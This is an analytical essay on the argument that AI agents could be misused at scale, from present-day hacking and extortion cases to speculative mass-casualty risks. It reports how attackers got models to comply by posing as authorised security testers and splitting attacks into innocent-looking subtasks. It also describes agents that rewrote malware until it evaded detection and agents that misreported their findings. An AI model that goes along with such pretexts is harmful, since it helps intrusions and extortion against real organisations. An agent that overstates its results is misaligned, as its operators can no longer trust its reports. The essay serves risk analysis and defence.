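# The argument that AI agents can be misused at scale, from today's tools to future systems

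## What does the argument claim, step by step?

People with harmful aims already get useful work out of AI agents, and one person can run many copies of an agent at once. The argument from misuse at scale holds that, as agents improve, this kind of misuse could let individuals and small groups kill very large numbers of people or, at the extreme, cause human extinction.

The argument is that advanced AI can be dangerous even if it does exactly what its users want, because a few of them want to cause harm. Several other arguments for AI danger depend on a machine that turns against its owners.

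### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. It plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says an agent may create files, act on the web and delegate tasks to other agents, "with little to no human oversight".

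*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a harmless example. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic told its model, Claude, to run an office vending machine at a profit by stocking what employees wanted, setting prices and managing the inventory. Claude noticed demand for speciality drinks and found products to meet it, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and finished the month at a loss. Some months later Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent as "CEO". This went much better in Anthropic's own offices but badly at the Wall Street Journal's, where the system gave away a PlayStation. The sums were trivial, but the trials had the features that matter for misuse. Claude was given a goal rather than a question and worked for long stretches with little supervision, and in the second trial one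 agent managed another.

An instance is one running copy of a model, the trained program at the core of an agent. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, but an operator can then run a thousand copies and pay only for the computing they use. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, call a system "scalable" if more computing power or more copies would let it do the same task many more times, and "efficient" if it does the task more quickly or cheaply than a person could. A facial recognition system is both, since its owner can apply it to many camera feeds for much less than human analysts would cost. Orchestration is software that divides a task among several agents and combines their work. Without it, each instance does a separate job.

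Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes by using an AI system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a study from Google DeepMind, distinguishes this from "malicious abuse", in which an attacker exploits the AI system itself. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the other means available, such as the internet. A person can easily misuse AI with little or no uplift. For example, a swindler who has an agent write letters that he would have written just as well himself is misusing AI, but he gains nothing from it except perhaps some time.

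Misuse is different from accidents and loss of control. Suppose that a hospital's computers stop working. This is misuse if a criminal told an agent to attack them, an accident if the hospital's own agent deleted the wrong files while tidying up, and loss of control if an agent is spreading through the network against the wishes of everyone responsible for it and nobody can readily stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, makes the same main distinction. It treats malicious use as one category and puts both unreliability and loss of control under "malfunctions". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by who bears primary responsibility, and notes that in misuse the AI "may function exactly as designed".

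The categories overlap, as Grey and Segerie acknowledge. For example, a person might deliberately release an uncontrolled agent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) classifies this as malicious use. The harm is intended, but once the agent is released, its maker has no more control over it than anyone else.

### The seven premises

Different writers state different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

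1. AI agents do useful work for malicious users.
2. One person can run many agents at once.
3. Agents will become much more capable than they are now.
4. Their help will extend to means of mass killing.
5. Some people will want to use those means.
6. Safeguards and defences will not stop all of these people.
7. The worst outcomes could include human extinction.

The claims about useful work (1) and numbers (2) concern the present, and anyone can check them against incidents, prices and experiments. The claims that capability will grow (3) and that it will extend to mass killing (4) are forecasts. Claim 3 could come true without claim 4, since agents might become superb programmers but remain poor at guiding laboratory work. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, holds that near and extreme risks lie on one spectrum, which would make the step from today's agents to later ones smaller than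 it looks.

The premise about motive (5) combines a fact with a forecast about human behaviour. Some people are known to want to kill on a vast scale. It is hard to predict what they would do with much better means because, as *The Adolescence of Technology* (Dario Amodei, 2026) points out, few people so far have had both the ability and the wish.

Premise 6 is also a forecast, and its strength comes mostly from the word "all". Safeguards are measures a developer uses to stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters, account monitoring and restricted access. Defences are measures everyone else takes, from repairing software to making vaccines. If together they stop each attempt with probability *q*, and there are *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − *q*ⁿ. With *q* at 99 per cent and a hundred attempts, that chance is about 63 per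 cent. The numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent (one arrest may lead the police to the next plotter, and one successful trick may spread), but the formula shows why proponents are not reassured by protection that works nearly every time. A critic should dispute the number of serious attempts, because with two instead of a hundred, and the same *q*, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

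AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, which Katja Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in 2024, sets out a version of the argument in numbered steps. It starts from the claim that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if developed. It then claims that AI will speed up their development and widen access to them, and concludes that AI therefore endangers humanity too. One variant applies directly to running many agents at once. Large projects have until now needed many people's labour, which hinders any project that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop, such as genocide. If AI supplies the labour, the organiser no longer needs willing accomplices, which removes this unplanned check.

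This variant shows two routes from agents to mass killing that the list of premises does not distinguish. An agent can serve as a workforce, in which case the number of instances matters a great deal, or as an expert advising the user, in which case a single instance might be enough. Amodei's main worry, that a model guides an unskilled person through making a biological weapon, depends almost entirely on the expert route. So premise 2 could be true and important for fraud and hacking but add rather little to the deadliest scenario.

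Grace and her co-authors also list counterarguments. One is that the variant about labour identifies an effect but "says nothing about its strength". This counterargument applies to the whole chain, and it seems right. Claims about "some people" and "not all" are weak, and few critics would deny them outright. The serious disagreement is over how much AI would help, how many people it would help, and how good the defences would be. A second counterargument is that if AI adds cognitive labour in general, it should also speed up the work of people who reduce such risks.

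### How much harm

Ordinary crime, such as fraud, theft and blackmail, is at the bottom of the scale. Bengio and colleagues regard AI-assisted harms of this kind as well documented, though systematic data on how common and severe they are remain scarce. Catastrophe begins with mass casualties or comparable damage and covers such a wide range that the term means little unless a number is given. Existential catastrophe, at the top, means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, for instance under a tyranny that nobody can ever remove.

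California's legislators had to choose a number. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a transparency law for developers of the largest AI models, on 29 September 2025. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* reproduces from the official source, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to one of two results:

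- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people; or
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
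- evades the control of its developer or user.

An earlier draft, which a committee of the California State Assembly analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people, so 50 is not a special number. The law also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion reflects the idea of uplift, under which a model's output counts only if it adds to what people could already find elsewhere, such as in a library.

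The definition fits misuse at scale rather badly in two ways. Ten thousand agents that each rob a different victim could take a billion dollars in total without any "single incident" of that size. And the clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so it may not apply to a criminal who closely supervises his agents while they break into a bank.

Grey and Segerie set a much higher threshold. They reserve "catastrophic" for harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and from which humanity can still recover. That is some 800 million people, about sixteen million times the Californian figure. Two people who agree that AI "poses a catastrophic risk" can therefore mean very different amounts of harm.

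Extinction does not follow from premises 1 to 6. If all six are true, some people will attempt mass killing with AI's help, and nobody will stop some of them. Even that does not guarantee a catastrophe, because an attempt that nobody stops can still fail on its own. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, though Hendrycks and colleagues say it wanted to bring about the end of the world.

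Suppose, though, that an attack succeeds and kills ten million. It would be among the worst crimes in history, and more than 99.8 per cent of humanity would survive it. Hendrycks and colleagues put the toll of the Black Death at 200 million, which they equate to four billion deaths today, and a plague of even that size would leave about half of the present population alive. To reach extinction the argument needs a further premise, roughly this one:

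Some of the methods AI makes available could kill everyone or leave the survivors permanently unable to recover, and no response would stop the harm in time.

That is a claim about biology, weapons and the resilience of societies, so evidence about fraud or hacking does not bear on it directly. Premise 7 as it stands is worded only as a "could", so someone who thinks the chance is one in ten and someone who thinks it is one in ten million can both accept it.

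### Who said what

The core of the argument is older than useful AI agents. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for Wired magazine. He compared twentieth-century weapons with what he expected from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical programmes had tended to need large-scale activities. The newer technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for the result. Self-replication alarmed him most, because an engineered organism or a tiny robot, unlike a bomb, can make more of itself.

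Joy considered copying in software, which he knew well from his work on networks, and thought it fairly harmless because at worst it disabled a machine or took down a network. He was thinking of programs that could do little besides spread, whereas the current argument is about copies that can write to people, order goods and give instructions. Joy also held that knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies. Amodei quotes Joy's essay with approval, but he thinks that certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how cannot be found with a search engine, and he worries that AI may supply them.

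Brundage and colleagues focused the argument on AI, which they expected to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks. Their clearest case is spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors fraudulent messages to one victim. Such messages work better than generic ones but take skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between quality and quantity. Automating the research and writing weakens that trade-off. More people can then carry out such attacks, existing attackers can carry out more of them, and attackers have reason to target people who previously weren't worth the effort.

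The report covers only technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, and it makes no claim about extinction. Even premise 1 was a forecast in 2018. The report identified no publicly documented attack that had used AI, although 62 per cent of respondents in a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within twelve months.

An extreme version of the argument had already appeared in 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that the potential damage from AI-accelerated technology in the wrong hands was "nearly limitless" if the acceleration was great enough. Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety developed this into a systematic account in 2023. They list malicious use as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, alongside competitive races, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. They stress that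 when many people have access to a dangerous technology, one of them is enough to cause devastation, and they say that engineered pandemics could threaten humanity's existence. They describe how small examples might escalate, using invented stories as illustrations. This identifies what to look out for but does not show how likely the escalation is, and they do not claim that it does.

Amodei's January 2026 essay states the misuse argument on its own most clearly. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, so he sells the technology he warns about. He writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He asks the reader to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of instances of a model more capable than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, working at ten to a hundred times human speed, alone or together. One danger is that this country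 has hostile aims of its own, but he supposes that problem solved. He then asks what harm remains if the geniuses do what people ask and anyone can rent one.

Amodei separates two kinds of misuse: destruction by terrorists and disturbed individuals, and seizures of power by governments or companies. Making a model perfectly obedient would not prevent misuse, because it would also obey a poisoner. Amodei fears biological attacks most, since he expects cyberattacks to kill far fewer people and thinks defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. But he writes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened "in the wild", some of them on a large scale and for state-sponsored espionage.

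## What have malicious users done with AI agents so far?

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. Since the summer of 2025 there have been many, and in some of them agents did most of the work. Outsiders know about these attacks mainly through Anthropic and Google, which catch criminals using their models and publish selected cases. Google also learns of attacks through its security firm, Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for clients. The best-described cases are nearly all computer crime or espionage, in which someone breaks into a network, copies data, and then sells it, studies it or threatens to publish it.

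### An extortionist and a spy operation, 2025

One criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The agent scanned the internet for ways in, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and chose which files to copy. It then used the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

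The criminal still played a large part, giving the agent a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing, and continuing to direct the operation.

People did much less in an operation that Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group") and attributes it to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

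The group had built orchestration software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude, so that each job looked innocent on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. The human operators chose the targets, and after that they mainly approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to get further in, and the final choice of data to take.

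Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several per second, but it does not show the calculation. Its examples suggest an even smaller human share, about 3 to 5 per cent of the combined time, although they leave out the work of building the system. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, Claude spent two to six hours emptying a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

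The agents were also unreliable. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its subjects include hacking, surveillance, the copying of models, and biological research that could support weapons development. None of the hackers used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so the hacking cases show what people did with somewhat weaker ones.

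The most extensive espionage case concerns GTG-20006, a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. Its agents registered web addresses, sent deceptive emails, watched for recipients who fell for them and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also maintained the group's malware, and when a security product began to detect some of it, they rewrote and retested the code until the product no longer detected it. Defenders have long relied on the time and money attackers need to rebuild their tools by hand, and this automation greatly reduces both.

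People made each targeting decision and adjusted the agents' instructions. Anthropic found that the group had planned, scouted or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole email from at least eight organisations, took the design details of a drone's vision system, and copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic does not say how long the whole campaign lasted.

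The criminal cases were faster. Anthropic banned several people it suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. One of them broke into a software company and used its systems to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same person then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let a holder into an account without a password, from over 40 corporate clients in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of this work. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Attackers also stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

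The affiliates typically gave an agent a broad goal, such as finding out what a stolen password could open, and let it work out how. Often they did not understand the victim's systems. They still chose how to make money from the results, and in the technology provider's case they put stolen material on a public website to force a payment. They also stole keys that gave customers access to AI models, and used them to run their own agents. One key worked for about three weeks, and they used it to attack other organisations at the first victim's expense.

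Two smaller operations are better evidence of who can now do this. In one of them, in the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, running the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. Claude helped write a working exploit for a previously undocumented weakness in widely used website software. The activist then built a search service on the dark web that let anyone look up, by name, people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

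The other operation, GTG-10007, was a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. It targeted about fifty organisations and kept agents searching security products for unknown flaws while its members were away. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group had ambitions abroad, but its members concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims within China.

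Some attackers failed to achieve their main goal. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attacker stole keys from one AI vendor, but every attempt to reach the model failed.

Google's reports describe a similar change over a few months. In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were seeing "productivity gains" in research, deception and malware writing. In its second-quarter report, it described a criminal using an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes AI helped develop the exploit, and this was the first such case it had identified (Google analyst Larsen, in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*).

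The best-known case comes from the September 2026 issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. In the second quarter of the year, a criminal seeking money broke into an organisation's cloud systems. From there, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions to set up a team of agents that searched the internet for vulnerable systems and collected passwords and keys from them. According to CyberInsider, the agents managed the scans and fixed errors without continuous human input. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours and stole thousands of third-party credentials. Google has not said how many organisations the credentials came from or what the attacker did with them.

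Google added that this was not fully autonomous hacking. It had not seen anyone use agents to find an unknown flaw and exploit it against real targets from start to finish. It had also seen a China-linked espionage group try to design an agent for scouting networks, but the group got only as far as trying to build the framework.

In the next issue of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, on 16 November 2026, Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Its main example was exploit_agent, a system its researchers found on an exposed server. The system analysed software updates to find the flaws they repaired, then wrote attacks for computers whose owners had not yet installed them (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). It could launch these attacks without a person directing each step. The server held data stolen from victims, and the operator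 seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Clues in Russian suggested that the operator spoke the language, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'*. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, and some of the AI-written exploits Google has seen do not work.

The slogan in the title of Mancini (2026), *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, goes further than Google's finding. Mancini reports that Google placed the threat at what it calls Stage 5, in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Also, exploit_agent attacked flaws for which a repair already existed. Turning a published repair into an attack is a different task from discovering an unknown flaw, so the November report does not contradict Google's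 caveat of September.

### What the 832 banned accounts did

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a better idea of what malicious users usually do than striking cases can. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use, so the sample is not random and does not include every account banned for such activity.

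About 69 per cent of the accounts used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malware, and 84 per cent used it to avoid detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. So the typical banned user wanted Claude to write code before an attack. Operations in which agents work inside the network, like those of GTG-1002 and the ShinyHunters affiliates, were a small minority.

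The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the user poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the rise. They use the score to rate how worrying a case is, not to predict whether an attack will succeed.

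The researchers claim that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk users better than technical skill does. There is good evidence that skill is a weak guide to risk. The correlation between a user's technical sophistication and the rest of the risk score was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Differences in skill therefore account for only about 8 per cent of that variation (0.28 squared). The correlation for the number of techniques a user employed was similar, at 0.27. GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users. In the researchers' view, it stood out because its software let agents carry an attack from one stage to the next.

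The case for orchestration is weaker because it depends heavily on GTG-1002. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for orchestration, so the researchers could not count it across the 832 accounts as they counted malware. The score also rises with the model's contribution, so users who hand more of the attack to agents will tend to score higher almost by definition. The 54 users whom Claude helped move through networks averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all users. That fits the researchers' claim about orchestration, but a person can also direct each of those moves by hand.

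### The dispute over GTG-1002

Security researchers criticised the GTG-1002 report as soon as it appeared. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it gave no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help others recognise an attacker. He added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Elsewhere he said the operational impact "should likely be zero", as BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports. A consultant who goes by "Kostas T" called the report "90% Flex 10% Value" in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Daniel Card, another researcher, called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

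Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. This helps the recipients defend themselves, but no one else can check the company's account.

Klein said that the hardest part was building the orchestration software, which people did, and that a person also had to review Claude's findings before it went on to the next step. "Autonomous" is a poor word for such an operation, which Klein himself called neither fully automatic nor fully agentic. But he estimated that without the agents, the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten. If that is even roughly right, the agents saved a lot of labour.

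Beaumont was right that the techniques were old. Anthropic's own report describes a reliance on common open-source tools. This is evidence against the claim that AI has invented new ways to break into computers, but the argument from misuse depends only on agents being useful to malicious people. Old methods can be very useful to them when many organisations have not fixed known weaknesses.

In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refuses to believe that attackers can make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". Models often refuse to help legitimate researchers, so he doubts that they would help spies. Anthropic's explanation is that the attackers used a false identity and split up the tasks. Google reported in May 2026 that state-linked attackers were using invented scenarios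 about security work on its own model, Gemini, which makes this method credible but does not confirm how often Claude complied.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said it had left out which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the results were. The 2026 reports do not settle these questions. For example, Anthropic writes that agents did "nearly all of the work" in the 34-hour theft but does not say how it measured the work.

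By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and Google had each described agents that worked for hours with little or no supervision. These reports greatly weaken an objection from 2025, when researchers found that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Google based its findings on Mandiant's investigations and its own tracking, according to CyberInsider, so they do not depend on Anthropic's.

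Even so, Google's agreement is weaker evidence than a disinterested party's would be. Google is a major investor in Anthropic, and it presented its November warning alongside AI Threat Defense, a set of its own products for finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic, which also sells AI for defence, recommends in the GTG-1002 report that security teams use it. Both companies gain customers if people believe that only AI can stop attacks that use AI. They also have a reason to play misuse down, since few companies want it known that criminals prefer their product. It is hard to say which motive is stronger.

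In the Russian case, Anthropic says Microsoft described in July 2026 how GTG-20006 reached its victims through hotel wifi. So a third company saw that part of the campaign, but this does not show how much of the work AI did.

News reports can also overstate the number of victims, so totals added up from headlines will be too high. CyberScoop's article on GTG-1002 opens by saying the group used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations", but Anthropic had counted about 30 targets and a handful of breaches. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that appeared only in plans or scouting.

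### Who is missing from the record

Anthropic writes that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they can't show how common each kind of misuse is, only that it is possible. The 832 accounts suggest that a reader who saw only these cases would greatly overestimate the average criminal.

Developers' reports are also biased in the opposite direction, because a company can only report the people it has caught. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a sensible Chinese state group would have built its own system instead of using an American one that monitors its users. She wondered whether GTG-1002 wanted the attention. A careful attacker can avoid such monitoring by running an open-weight model on hardware they control. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six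 Hours* (2026) reports that Google suspects at least one China-linked group of doing this in cloud systems the group had broken into. The developers' reports probably contain too many spectacular cases and too few discreet ones, but nobody knows how many.

### Would it have happened without AI?

Some attacks that used AI might have happened without it. GTG-1002's backers could presumably have hired Klein's ten people, in which case AI mainly saved them money and perhaps let them attack more targets. ShinyHunters was already stealing data for ransom. Anthropic acknowledges that this criminal trade is older than AI but says AI has made it larger and more harmful.

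The French-speaking activist's case is more likely to involve harm that would not have happened without AI. One person working alone cannot easily recruit nine skilled accomplices for a political vendetta, and each of them might talk to the police. Needing ten fewer workers may be convenient for a state, but it could decide whether someone like this activist can run a campaign at all. Claude gave the North Korean workers in Anthropic's August 2025 report skill more than extra labour. They used it to get and keep remote programming jobs with foreign companies, and seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without it. The regime had run such schemes before, but its workers used to need extensive training.

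These judgements about particular people are plausible, but they aren't measurements. Anthropic says it assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, but its case studies have no comparison group. A proper measurement would compare similar attackers with and without agents, or figures for the same kind of attack before and after agents became good at it. A fast break-in is weak evidence of uplift, since criminals used automatic scanning tools long before they had language models. In a Google statement that Matthews quotes, John Hultquist, chief analyst of the company's threat intelligence group, said attackers mostly still go after known flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale". Hultquist is well placed to know, but he didn't give a baseline for that comparison either.

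If agents had multiplied serious attacks tenfold, the increase would probably show up in total losses or the number of breaches, even if nobody could say which attacks had used AI. Neither Anthropic's case studies nor the published accounts of Google's reports contain such totals. The annual breach report by the telecoms company Verizon would be a natural outside check, but Guru and colleagues say its 2026 edition includes some of their own results, so its evidence on AI partly overlaps with theirs. Systematic data are still scarce, as Bengio and colleagues noted.

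### Losses and deaths

The clearest figures for money lost are for stolen computing. Criminals have broken into companies' cloud accounts and used them to run AI systems. Matthews reports figures from Google showing that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and that the total reached $1 million in the worst cases. The other sums are amounts that criminals demanded or hoped to get. For instance, the Russian-speaking criminal who later attacked the AI companies sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for an earlier victim's data, and Anthropic does not report that anyone paid.

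These amounts are far below California's threshold of $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It would take 400 payments of $2.5 million to reach it. However, cleaning up after a large breach can cost much more than the ransom, and these figures also leave out the harm to people whose health records or political opinions are now for sale. Stolen military secrets may also lead to deaths later, in ways that are hard to trace.

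No published case describes a mass-casualty attack, and none of the hacking cases reports a death caused by the agents' work. The 2025 extortionist's targets included healthcare providers and emergency services, so the attack could have been deadly. But the criminal copied data and threatened to publish it, rather than locking the victims' computers as ransomware does. The closest any case comes to physical sabotage is a boast by some ShinyHunters affiliates that they could control the current in electric-car chargers at the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

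Evidence from two companies with different views of the problem indicates that agents have already let criminals and spies work much faster and reach more targets. The cases of the extortionist and the activist also show that one person can now attack dozens of organisations within weeks. This is good evidence for the argument's first premise and some evidence for its second. In nearly all these cases, however, the attackers used agents that ran continuously at low cost to commit kinds of crime that people had committed for years, and they wanted to get money, steal secrets or embarrass opponents. Cases of password theft have little bearing on whether agents could give a would-be mass killer the means to kill.

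## How much does running many agents at once add?

How much a hundred agents help a person depends on whether they are used against a hundred victims, against one well-defended victim, or on a single job that would take one agent too long. Most of the criminals caught in 2025 and 2026 went after many victims, and the benefit is easiest to work out in that case.

### More targets

An attacker who wants money will attack anyone who brings in more, on average, than the attack costs. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, it pays when the gain *G* from a success satisfies

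*G* > *c* / *p*

Suppose one scam attempt in a hundred succeeds. If each attempt takes $200 worth of a scammer's time, the scam is profitable only against people who can lose more than $20,000. If an agent does the same work for $1, that threshold falls to $100, and most adults in a rich country have that much to lose.

Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, applies this reasoning to spear phishing, the tailored fraud that Brundage and colleagues had singled out seven years earlier. Researching and writing to each victim takes a person hours or days and costs hundreds of dollars. Carlini expects language models to do the same work for a tiny fraction of the cost, and notes that models had become 100 times cheaper in three years. He adds that most people are not ruthless enough to cheat the elderly out of their savings, a limit that the formula leaves out. A model that follows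 orders removes that limit too. He believes the argument extends to other kinds of attack, but he works through only phishing.

The $1 in the example is about right. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) lists Anthropic's best generally available model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. One dollar buys 25,000 tokens of writing, enough for a long correspondence, although reading up on the victim would use some of the money. A cheaper model could probably also do the job.

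Two things would raise the threshold again. Success rates may fall as people become used to convincing messages and filters improve. At one success in a thousand, a victim would need at least $1,000 to be worth targeting. Criminals also have some costs only after a theft succeeds, such as moving the money without being caught. If that costs $300 per theft, the threshold in the original example rises from $100 to $400, and cheaper agents can't bring it below $300. Criminals who steal passwords have fewer such costs, which may be one reason the six-hour campaign that Google described targeted credentials.

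### More attempts at one target

The formula for plots that face imperfect safeguards also applies to repeated attempts at one target. If each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is again 63 per cent after a hundred attempts, and it rises to 95 per cent after three hundred. On this formula, an attacker with a poor agent and enough money to run it many times does nearly as well as one with an excellent agent.

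But copies of one model are not independent, because they have the same training and tend to fail at the same things. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every copy always fails at the same half of all tasks and has a 2 per cent chance of success on each of the others. The average chance per attempt is still 1 per cent. But the chance that at least one of a hundred copies succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), or 43 per cent, and even a million copies cannot raise it above 50 per cent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) derives the same effect in a more general model, in which shared failures set a minimum error rate that extra copies cannot reduce.

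The economist Phil Trammell (2026) discusses research by identical AIs in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He writes that even if every instance of a model were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be so similar that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He calls the lack of diversity in today's models "a severe limitation", but expects developers to be able to reduce it because neural networks are easier to reshape than brains.

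This ceiling applies only to an attacker with a single target. A thief who sends each of the hundred copies to a different, unrelated company again has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, because some of the companies will be among those the model can handle. Shared weaknesses are therefore a smaller problem for a thief, who can steal from any company, than for a saboteur who wants to shut down one particular power station. The saboteur's failed attempts may also alert the people guarding it.

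### Faster completion of one large project

In the 1960s the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program runs on many processors if part of it cannot be divided. The same formula applies to agents. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *N* agents speed up the whole by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

If a tenth of the work can't be divided among agents, a hundred agents finish about nine times as fast as one, and adding more can never make the work more than ten times as fast. A project that takes one agent a year would take a hundred agents about 40 days and a thousand agents about 37.

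Trammell gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of extra engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. Malicious projects have similar delays, since agents have to wait for a delivery to arrive or for a victim to open an email, and often for their own operator. If human review was 4 per cent of the work in the GTG-1002 spy operation, about the share in Anthropic's examples, and only one person could do it, extra agents could never make the operation more than 25 times faster unless the operator reviewed less.

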